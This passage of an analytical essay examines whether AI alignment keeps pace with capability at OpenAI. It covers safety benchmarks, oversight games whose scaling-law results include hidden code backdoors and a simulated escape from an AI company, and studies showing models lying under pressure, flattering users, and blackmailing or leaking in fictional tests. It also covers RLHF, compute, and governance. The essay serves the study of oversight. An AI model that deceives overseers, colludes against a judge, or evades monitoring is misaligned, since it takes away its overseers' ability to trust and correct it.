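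Averaging several tests doesn't remove the difficulty. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, which reports the mean of five benchmarks. On three of the five, the average pass rate is between 0.92 and 0.94 and almost every model passes almost every item, which leaves little room to show further progress. Such an average can rank models for some purposes, according to the paper, but it can't support claims about a specific kind of safety, which safety decisions often depend on.

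The source of a safety score also matters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that follows new government regulation, entirely because filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Such filters are part of what the February 2023 post calls "safety progress", but they add nothing to the "degree of alignment" that Altman described to Fridman, so these scores would count toward one version of his ratio and not the other.

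### Oversight as a contest

One way to put overseers and the systems they oversee on a common scale is to make them compete. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with language models. Scalable oversight is the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. They called the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, and rated both with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

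P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

A Guard rated equal to its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one contest in eleven. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Engels and colleagues then fitted a curve for how skill in a game depends on general ability. They expected skill to stay flat up to some minimum general ability, then rise steadily, then level off once a model plays as well as the game allows.

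In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third model, the Guard, judges who wins. On questions about common misconceptions, judges did better as their general ability rose, but more capable debaters gained no advantage. This is encouraging because it suggests that persuasive systems won't necessarily overpower a good judge.

The next calculation was for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Success generally falls as the gap between the first overseer and the final system widens. At a gap of 400 general rating points, with the best number of steps, success in debate was 51.7%, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. The debate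 curve levels off near 50% only because guessing does that well, which isn't true of the other three games. At the same gap, success was 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding a backdoor hidden in computer code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company.

These percentages are rough, and 51.7% is not the chance of controlling a real system. The general ratings of the models in the study run from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the observed data. The researchers also told the models to play the adversary, and a real adversary might behave differently. In the debate game, the debaters might collude against the judge.

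The method is still the closest we have to a measurement of R(C). Rearranging the Elo formula shows that an overseer who must win 99% of single contests needs a rating about 800 points above its opponent's on that task. An overseer that is less capable in general can still have this lead if the task favours it. Code review partly favoured the overseer in this study, because models struggled to write a working backdoor. Staying ahead also means winning repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that if any one failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control shrinks with every round. At a failure rate of 1% per round, it drops below one half after 69 rounds.

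### The "false dichotomy" and RLHF

Altman explained the February post's "false dichotomy" claim more fully to Fridman. In The Singju Post's transcript, he warns against treating alignment and capability as "orthogonal vectors", or directions in which developers could move independently. He thought that better alignment techniques lead to better capabilities, and vice versa. He said RLHF and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, sound like alignment work but also help make much more capable models. He acknowledged important exceptions but did not list them.

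RLHF is a good test of the claim. It mostly changes what a model tries to do with the knowledge it already has, so it is an alignment technique by the usual definition. But a model that won't try a task is as useless to a paying customer as one that can't do it, so for the company selling the model, the same change also counts as a gain in capability.

A technique of this kind can improve the ratio and still increase the danger. In the worked example, suppose a new method had added 3 units to both safety and capability by the time of the second model. The ratio for that period would have been 11/13 (about 0.85) instead of 0.8. But the model's capability would have been 33, which requires about 54 units of safety, and the company would have had only 31, so the shortfall would have grown from 17 units to 23. At that point on the curve, a method has to add more than three units of safety for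 each unit of capability to reduce the shortfall. Bostrom's neutral developments are neutral only if the need for safety grows no faster than capability.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone had implemented the basic solution and seen how it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as training models through debate, use many of the same components as RLHF. As for whether RLHF sped up AI development, he thought imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, and that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later anyway. His wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days earlier. He also rejected the assumption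 that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment.

One commenter replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated that this added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it had a convenient interface and the public knew little about earlier progress. He expected that a model trained on good sample dialogues would have had much the same effect.

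OpenAI had released models that allowed a rough test of this. text-davinci-002 learned from examples that human reviewers had rated highly, and its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference. Other commenters noted that the underlying data might have changed too, so the difference may not be due to RLHF alone. The commenter who had raised the objection later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved badly enough to be commercially unviable. If that account of its training is right, the example counts against Christiano's view.

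The two were closer on the numbers than they first appeared. When the commenter explained that total AI investment in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano was probably willing to accept the $10 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the $10 billion would do several times more to speed up AGI than most AI investment, and saw some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more. These are guesses by two informed people, but they suggest that any harm from RLHF came less from the technique than from the competition that followed a successful product.

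Christiano's most general argument also supports the February post's claim that OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models. He expected most effective safety work to happen on systems much closer to being dangerous, because only those would show the failures that matter, such as deceiving their overseers. This is a good reason to do safety research on the strongest models available, but a weaker reason to build the next one, because researchers could also spend longer on the models they already have. Christiano answered that slowing down now would lead to faster and more abrupt progress later. Another commenter asked whether it would be even better if everyone agreed not to rush.

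### Safetywashing

If safety and capability are as close as Altman told Fridman, models that score higher on tests of one should also score higher on tests of the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer.

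| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text adventure games | −49.9% |
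| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, the benchmarks in the top three rows are effectively capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely tied to capability in this way. A company could improve its results on these benchmarks just by training a larger model and then announce progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They recommend that anyone who introduces a new safety test report its correlation with capability, and that developers claim better safety only where it has improved by more than capability alone would explain.

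The lower rows count at least as strongly against the "false dichotomy" claim. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge useful for weapons. The weapons result is nearly true by definition, since models score better on that test by knowing less, but the sycophancy result is not. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not.

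A defender of alignment research can fairly reply that the study shows a fault in the tests. MT-Bench measures which answers people like, which isn't the difficult part of aligning a superintelligence. Ren and colleagues partly agree. They write that current alignment benchmarks fail to capture the dangerous cases if those cases persist in more capable models. The models studied also date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation across many companies' models doesn't establish what happens when one company improves its own.

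Richard Ren then led an attempt to build a better test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which separates honesty from accuracy by asking each model the same thing twice. A neutral question reveals what the model takes to be true, and a second prompt gives it a reason to say otherwise, for instance by asking for a press statement. The model counts as inaccurate if its neutral answer is wrong, and as lying if it contradicts that answer under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

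Later studies mostly find a weaker relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was capable and comparatively safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) collects preliminary reports of more capable models misbehaving more, and notes that agents often recognise an unsafe action and take it anyway. In Wang and colleagues' study, more capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. The correlation weakened to −0.16 across 40 models, but that change could be due to chance.

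The evidence supports Altman's remark to Fridman for properties that depend on knowledge, such as avoiding misconceptions. Capability alone has not improved honesty under pressure, or reduced sycophancy or the willingness to do harm. These three properties matter most to the risk of losing control, so the evidence does not support a general claim that safety rises with capability. Nor does it support a general claim that safety falls.

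### Whether the ratio survives

Researchers also disagree about which benchmarks measure alignment and which measure capabilities. *Safetywashing* lists the Chatbot Arena rating as an alignment benchmark, while Engels and colleagues use it to measure general intelligence and *PropensityBench* uses it to measure general capability. *Safetywashing* treats GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a benchmark for overseeing superhuman systems, while Wang and colleagues use it to measure capability. A company whose next model improved on both benchmarks could count the gains as alignment and report that the ratio of alignment to capabilities had risen, or count them as capabilities and report that it had fallen.

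The ratio of alignment to capability can be meaningful even if the two are correlated. Household debt and household income tend to rise together, and banks still care about the ratio between them. But if alignment came automatically with capability, capability would determine the ratio, and no company could raise it by choosing to. The February 2023 post says that raising it is important, so the post depends on the exceptions Altman mentioned to Fridman, where alignment and capability differ. A company would have to look for progress in those cases.

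Researchers can sometimes measure a safety property separately from capability by splitting a mixed measure into its parts. One such property is calibration. A well-calibrated model that reports 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. *Safetywashing* found a 95.5% correlation between the accuracy of language models and a common measure, the Brier score. But the Brier score is the sum of two terms, one for calibration error and one that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Without the second term, the correlation fell to 20.1%. The MASK benchmark similarly separates honesty from accuracy. Each result could let a developer compare progress on one property with progress in capability without counting the same gain twice, though neither measures safety as a whole.

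OpenAI has since become more tentative about the relationship. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a later post, says the company does not yet fully understand or measure how capabilities, safety and alignment are related, and that safety is harder to measure than skill at mathematics. It says OpenAI is looking for alignment methods that "improve rather than break" as models become more intelligent, and for ways to optimise safety and capability under a single objective. Success would make it easier for safety to keep pace, but it would also make the ratio harder to calculate, because a single objective does not measure safety and capability separately.

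Even a clean ratio for one property would not show how much of that property is enough. MASK compared leading models in 2025, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. A developer could raise that figure faster with every release and satisfy the February 2023 post each time. Whether 60% or 90% would be enough depends on what people allow the model to do.

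## OpenAI's mission and the case for building anyway

OpenAI cites its mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as its reason for building a technology that its chief executive fears. The mission leaves open whether alignment has to come first, or even whether OpenAI should build AGI at all. The company answered these questions more fully in its 2018 charter, the February 2023 post and two posts from 2026, and its answers have changed more than its mission has.

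### What the mission requires

OpenAI's mission describes an outcome but doesn't specify who should achieve it. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Brockman has put it more bluntly: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of legal and AI experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, quoted this remark in an open letter. The group argued that building AGI is only one way the company has chosen to pursue its mission, and that the mission must take priority if the two conflict.

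The Charter gives a reason to build under the heading "Technical leadership", where OpenAI wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If this claim about how organisations gain influence is false, the mission gives OpenAI little reason to build anything.

The mission requires alignment more directly. AGI that people can't control might still turn out well for them, but nobody would have ensured that it did. A developer that takes "ensure" seriously therefore needs alignment good enough for the system it is about to build, which is the threshold reading of Altman's condition. So the mission requires adequate alignment from whoever builds AGI, but it requires OpenAI to be a builder only if that is the best way to influence the result.

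The OpenAI Charter expresses concern that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

The promise applies only when a careful rival is ahead. It does not require OpenAI to stop in the cases where Altman's condition matters most, which are when the leading rival is careless, or when OpenAI is in the lead and its alignment work is behind its capabilities.

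The clause may soon apply. The open letter quotes Altman's prediction that AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. If he is right, then from January 2027 there is a better-than-even chance that somebody will build AGI within two years. But the clause requires a particular careful rival to have that chance, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualifies.

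### The 2023 argument and the oil company

OpenAI's February 2023 post contains most of an argument for building AGI despite the danger. With the Charter's claim about influence added, it has four premises:

1. The benefits of AGI are too great for society to give it up for ever.
2. Releasing weaker systems first makes it less likely that people will have only one chance to get AGI right.
3. The safest course is for AGI to arrive soon and for the takeoff after it to be slow.
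4. A developer at the front of the field can shape how AGI turns out.

Scott Alexander answered the post before GPT-4 came out, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagined ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change. The company had consulted leading environmentalists, and it promised to do everything they asked once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched, and then wonder why the company planned to keep pumping oil until then.

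Alexander acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. Every half degree of warming does some harm, but GPT-3 hurt nobody, so an AI company has a better excuse for changing its behaviour later. He objected that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because work that speeds up capabilities leaves less time to get alignment ready. In 2022, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043, which gave alignment researchers about twenty years. By early 2023 the forecast was 2031, which gave them eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but his argument depends only on the direction of the change.

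### A permanent ban and a six-month pause

The post says that stopping AGI development forever is neither possible nor desirable. Altman already doubted that it was possible before OpenAI existed. In a 2015 email quoted in the open letter, he wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

A footnote in the full text of *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes a ban look more feasible than this. Altman writes that AGI will apparently need huge amounts of computing power, "and thus the world will know who is working on it", which he considers lucky. This would also make AGI easier for governments to restrict than something a small team could build unnoticed.

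The best-known proposal of 2023 was much more modest than a permanent ban. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on models more advanced than GPT-4. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if developers could not quickly agree to pause. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the signatories.

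Altman replied in April by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reports that he agreed with parts of the letter but found it "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In May he told the Senate that the company had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

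OpenAI's plans for GPT-5 were thus close to what the letter's signatories wanted from it, but they wanted a commitment from every developer. The Decoder expected Google to have Gemini, its most powerful system to date, later that year. A company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors, which is why the signatories wanted government enforcement as a last resort.

Altman's complaint about nuance was partly fair. "More advanced than GPT-4" doesn't identify a dangerous ability, and a pause needs a test for when it can end. But his own post was no more precise. He wrote that developers will probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and may "at some point" need to limit the growth of computing power, but he didn't identify either moment. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the 22-word extinction statement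 he signed in May was hardly more nuanced than the letter he had criticised. The statement also didn't include any specific request of OpenAI.

The premise is a good reason not to give up on AGI permanently, but it is not a reason against waiting six months, or even ten years. Any argument against delay has to come from the other premises.

### Many chances or one

In his draft of the February post, Altman wrote that releasing less powerful systems would "avoid" a situation where people have one shot to get AGI right. Soares commented that he didn't think it would, and the published version uses "minimize" instead. According to *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, Soares also suspected that the idea was a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making systems more capable.

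For many risks, the case for gradual release is strong. Users find faults that the developers didn't think of, schools and employers adjust, and legislators can try the product they mean to regulate. Soares worried about a different risk. Overseers can correct a system as often as they like while it is too weak to escape them, but the first system strong enough to escape may give them only one chance. Releasing weaker systems first doesn't remove that danger. Soares argued the point only briefly. He said he expected sharp changes that continuous release would not smooth out, and that researchers can also learn about existing systems by studying their internal workings.

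Alexander thought gradual release was a good idea but that OpenAI wasn't practising it. A developer that wanted society to adjust would release one system, then wait until people had adapted and alignment researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot and released GPT-4, all within four months.

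The fullest defence of the policy is *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025. In it, OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump and now sees progress as continuous. On the first view, developers can only practise for the jump by treating the weak systems they already have with outsized caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious uses. On the second, developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

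In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that releasing models was helpful for the time being. He disagreed most with the document's assumption that AI can remain a "mere tool" under human direction. His objection to gradual release concerned "phase changes", points at which the existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the safety required could jump even while capability rises smoothly. He thought that GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 were plausible past examples of phase changes, though not disastrous ones, and that the most important were still to come. Capabilities that break the safeguards are also likely to make a failure more dangerous.

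Mowshowitz also drew a different lesson from GPT-2 than OpenAI has. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the caution over that model "a misplaced worry" that led OpenAI to discover gradual release. Mowshowitz had already pointed out in his commentary on the 2025 document that nobody knew beforehand that the model was harmless. Critics had wanted OpenAI to publish it in full immediately, which the company could not have reversed. Holding it back let OpenAI test the fear while it could still turn the model off. Mowshowitz thinks gradual release can work very well, but only if the developer uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

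OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may limit access to trusted users, or release tools the model has made while keeping the model private. The 2023 post also says that OpenAI would significantly change its release plans if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. Soares found the draft of that passage too vague to understand.

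The Hugging Face incident exposed another limit of gradual release, because OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack. Developers encounter each new level of capability before the public does, so public experience with weaker models offers limited protection against a failure inside the lab. Gradual release is still a good way to prepare society, but it gives much weaker assurance against a loss of control.

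### Short timelines and unused computing power

The February post repeats Altman's January view that the safest combination is AGI soon with a slow takeoff, and attributes it to "many of us". A slow takeoff is attractive because it gives researchers time to experiment and society time to adapt. The preference for AGI soon is more surprising. Altman's reasons are that coordination seems easier on short timelines and that there would be "less of a compute overhang".

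A compute overhang is computing power that exists but that developers aren't yet using for their most advanced AI. Suppose the largest training run uses 10,000 chips and the world has a million suitable ones. If someone discovered a much better training method, they could use it on a hundred times as many chips as soon as they could rent them. If developers were already using most of the million, the discovery would still help, but a further hundredfold expansion would require new factories and power stations.

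Alexander's essay reconstructs the safety argument for finding the best algorithms early. People could probably cope with AI systems with an IQ of 200, learn from them, and even get their help with alignment, so they should want as long as possible before systems with an IQ of 1,000 arrive. If researchers find the best algorithms early, the bottleneck becomes hardware, which grows slowly and conspicuously. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers will need time to raise $1 billion. If researchers hold back, an IQ-200 system might find the missing algorithms itself and improve very quickly on existing machines.

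*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* discusses several conditions the argument depends on. The overhang has to be lower now than it would be later, and time during takeoff has to be worth more than time before it. The essay also raises an objection to pauses like the one proposed in the 2023 letter. A moratorium on large training runs would itself create an overhang, because chips would accumulate while nobody could use them for training. This is a better reply to the letter than the one Altman gave at MIT, though a six-month pause would probably add little overhang.

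OpenAI's later conduct fits the argument poorly. At the same MIT event, Altman said "we're at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models" (Musto, 2023, *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*). He expected OpenAI to improve its models in other ways. Two years later the company was buying computing power on an enormous scale. A later author comment on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* put its 2025 deals at up to $1.5 trillion. In April 2026 Altman acknowledged that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looked weird.

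A company that orders chips on this scale adds to the world's stock, whereas the overhang argument assumes that the stock grows by itself and developers choose only how quickly to use it. If OpenAI trains on the new chips immediately, the overhang may stay small, but capabilities rise faster and alignment researchers have less time. If it uses them mainly to serve customers, the purchases increase the overhang, because OpenAI could reassign the chips to training when someone finds a better method.

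One commenter replied that the chips essay was wrong about what "fast takeoff" means. How fast a takeoff goes is separate from when it starts, so more chips could bring AGI sooner without speeding up the move from AGI to superintelligence. That is correct, and large data centres are at least easy to see. But it doesn't show that buying chips slows the takeoff, and the 2023 argument depends on a slower takeoff to make up for the lost time.

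OpenAI's leaders now give other reasons for buying so much computing power. Altman links the purchases to "universal prosperity", because cheap and plentiful computing power would let everyone use AI. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote on OpenAI's website in September 2026 that the company had sought far more computing power than it first planned because this seemed the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. That reason would justify the purchases even if they increased the overhang.

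The claim about coordination is no stronger. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, was willing to believe that short timelines could help developers coordinate, but only if they were seriously trying to. The commenter thought releasing ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse.

### What a lead is worth

Alexander also reconstructed the argument for staying ahead. If careful developers have a two-year lead over careless ones, they can use it to slow down now or just before dangerous systems appear. Slowing down now would give alignment researchers two more years to study how to stop chatbots from saying offensive things, while slowing down later would give them two more years to study how to stop AGI from inventing superweapons. The argument holds that the later years are more valuable, so the careful developers should keep going at full speed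 and save their lead until then.

This works only if OpenAI's lead lasts. Alexander observed that OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. Small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. He thought OpenAI's research had advanced the whole field. OpenAI must also be willing to give up its lead when its product is most valuable, and governments must respond sensibly to the first serious accident.

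The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to doubted they needed stronger models so soon. They had plenty to do with the existing ones and would have preferred to understand those before the next generation arrived. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

Alexander's harshest criticism was that OpenAI had started the race it now wanted to win. In the early 2010s, people worried about alignment hoped to let DeepMind work slowly and without rivals. OpenAI's founders thought that a company owned by Google and answerable to its shareholders should not be the one to build AGI. Both concerns were reasonable, because a second laboratory made it less likely that Google would control AGI alone but also gave Google a reason to hurry.

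Being at the front has probably given OpenAI some of the influence the Charter promised. Altman testified to the Senate less than six months after ChatGPT came out, and senators would probably not have given a small research charity as much attention. On the evidence so far, though, OpenAI's lead has done more to speed up its competitors than to make them careful. Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in spending on AI, and said it helped turn OpenAI into a product company.

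### The safeguards after October 2025

In the 2023 post, Altman offered OpenAI's corporate structure as a reason to trust it with this strategy. He cited the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival, a cap on shareholders' returns, and control by a nonprofit that could override commercial interests. The nonprofit could even cancel equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it. Soares, who disagreed with much of the post, praised the cap and the Charter clause.

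This structure dated from 2019, when OpenAI decided that donations could not pay for the computing power it needed and created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft, its largest investor, could earn at most 100 times its initial $1 billion investment, or $100 billion, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The cap was meant to affect safety as well as the distribution of wealth. Investors who have reached the cap gain nothing more from a risky release, but the cap is high, and until they reach it they have the usual incentives.

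Investors then pressed OpenAI to remove the cap. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without caps. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under this proposal, the nonprofit would have lost control. After public opposition and negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed a revised version of the conversion on 28 October 2025.

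| Safeguard in the 2023 post | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cap on shareholders' returns | Dropped |
| Nonprofit control over commercial interests | Kept for safety and security; much weaker elsewhere |
| Power to cancel equity for safety | Absent from OpenAI's account of the new structure |
| Promise to assist a careful rival | Kept as a published principle, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

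The nonprofit still has substantial power over safety decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

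In other areas, the nonprofit acts mainly through its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When the deal closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the new arrangement a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's earlier control, but a great improvement on the original proposal. It also calls it regrettable that the rule about considering only the mission does not explicitly cover lobbying and other commercial decisions.

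The nonprofit has also lost its special right to govern AGI. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence excluded them, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft now keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI models, through 2032.

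The change in financial incentives is the clearest break with the 2023 post. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of $500 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit will receive further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would value the company at more than roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Not For Private Gain warned that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would serve the public better, and could bias the safety committee's decisions about releases.

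Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit will have more money for its charitable work as the company grows, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI risks. That may do a great deal of good. But Altman had presented the cap as a way to reduce the temptation to pursue unlimited value, and under the new arrangement the body responsible for safety also profits without limit from the company's growth.

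### The same mission with different principles

OpenAI's mission has changed more in its tax filings than in its public statements. US nonprofits have to describe their mission each year, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the wording for 2016 to 2024. In the first filing, OpenAI's goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI. In 2021 OpenAI changed the goal to "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence", and in 2022 it specified that this AI should benefit humanity "safely". In 2024 it replaced the description with one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

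Willison noticed that the mission statement no longer mentioned safety or disavowed financial motives. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the loss of "safely" to the restructuring. But the 2024 filing also dropped the words "to build", which returned the mission in the tax filings to the Charter's version, and that version never contained "safely" either. Read literally, the 2021 to 2023 filings required OpenAI to build AGI, and the present wording does not. The loss of "safely" matters less because other documents still protect safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) still describes the nonprofit's mission as including safe development, and the rule binding the company's directors on safety is more specific than the word "safely" was.

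In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman repeats the mission and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The Charter had a separate heading for long-term safety. Altman now discusses safety mainly under resilience, which means preparing society as a whole for AI's risks. He adds that OpenAI must make safe systems and continue its alignment research. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further with our work".

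That commitment is broader than the Charter's because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, but it is less definite. Altman doesn't say what would trigger it or promise to stop competing. His list also omits the promise to assist a rival. Euronews (2026) overstated the change when it concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because OpenAI has left the Charter on its website and agreed with California to publish it as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. The agreement requires advance notice of changes to the mission but not to the Charter. In the same post, Altman promises to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't explain how the new list relates to the Charter.

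Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) repeated the mission in *Built for broad benefit* and said it "means building systems that help people do more of what they choose". Their three goals for the company are an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, and do not include helping another developer succeed. In 2018 building AGI was one way to fulfil the mission, but by June 2026 OpenAI's leaders said it was part of what the mission meant.

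They also wrote that powerful systems must remain safe, aligned with human intent and under human control. They wanted an international organisation that could slow the most advanced AI development when necessary, so that safety and alignment "can keep pace". Altman's demand that alignment "stay ahead" came three months later.

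## Using AI to do the alignment research

OpenAI's main plan for helping alignment keep pace with capabilities is to have AI do much of the research. Models improve every few months and human researchers don't, so people working alone would probably fall behind, while an AI researcher would improve along with the models it studied. OpenAI has had this plan since early 2023, but the team it created to carry out the plan lasted only ten months, and the goal has since changed from an automated alignment researcher to an automated AI researcher in general.

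### The plan of 2023

According to the February 2023 post, OpenAI planned in the shorter term to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of complex models and monitor complex systems. In the longer term, it wanted AI to help come up with better alignment techniques.

The short-term step addresses RLHF's reliance on human judgement. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment in 2023, said in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that AI progress lets models do harder tasks but doesn't raise the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate. He expected RLHF to start failing once models passed that limit. AI assistance could raise the limit. For example, someone judging a summary of a long novel could check it against AI-written summaries of the chapters instead of reading the whole book, while still making the final judgement themselves.

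In the longer-term step, AI also does the inventing. Leike and Sutskever turned this into a research programme in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that OpenAI had no way to steer or control it, and that RLHF would not scale to it. The new Superalignment team, which they would co-lead, aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and align stronger systems step by step. Starting at human level matters because people have some chance of checking a researcher about as capable as they are.

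The team first had to align this automated researcher, and planned to find a training method for tasks that people can't judge well. To do this, it would give human evaluators AI help and study how models generalise from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. It would then search the trained model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check that its methods caught them. This is a sensible test, but it covers only the kinds of misalignment that researchers think to plant.

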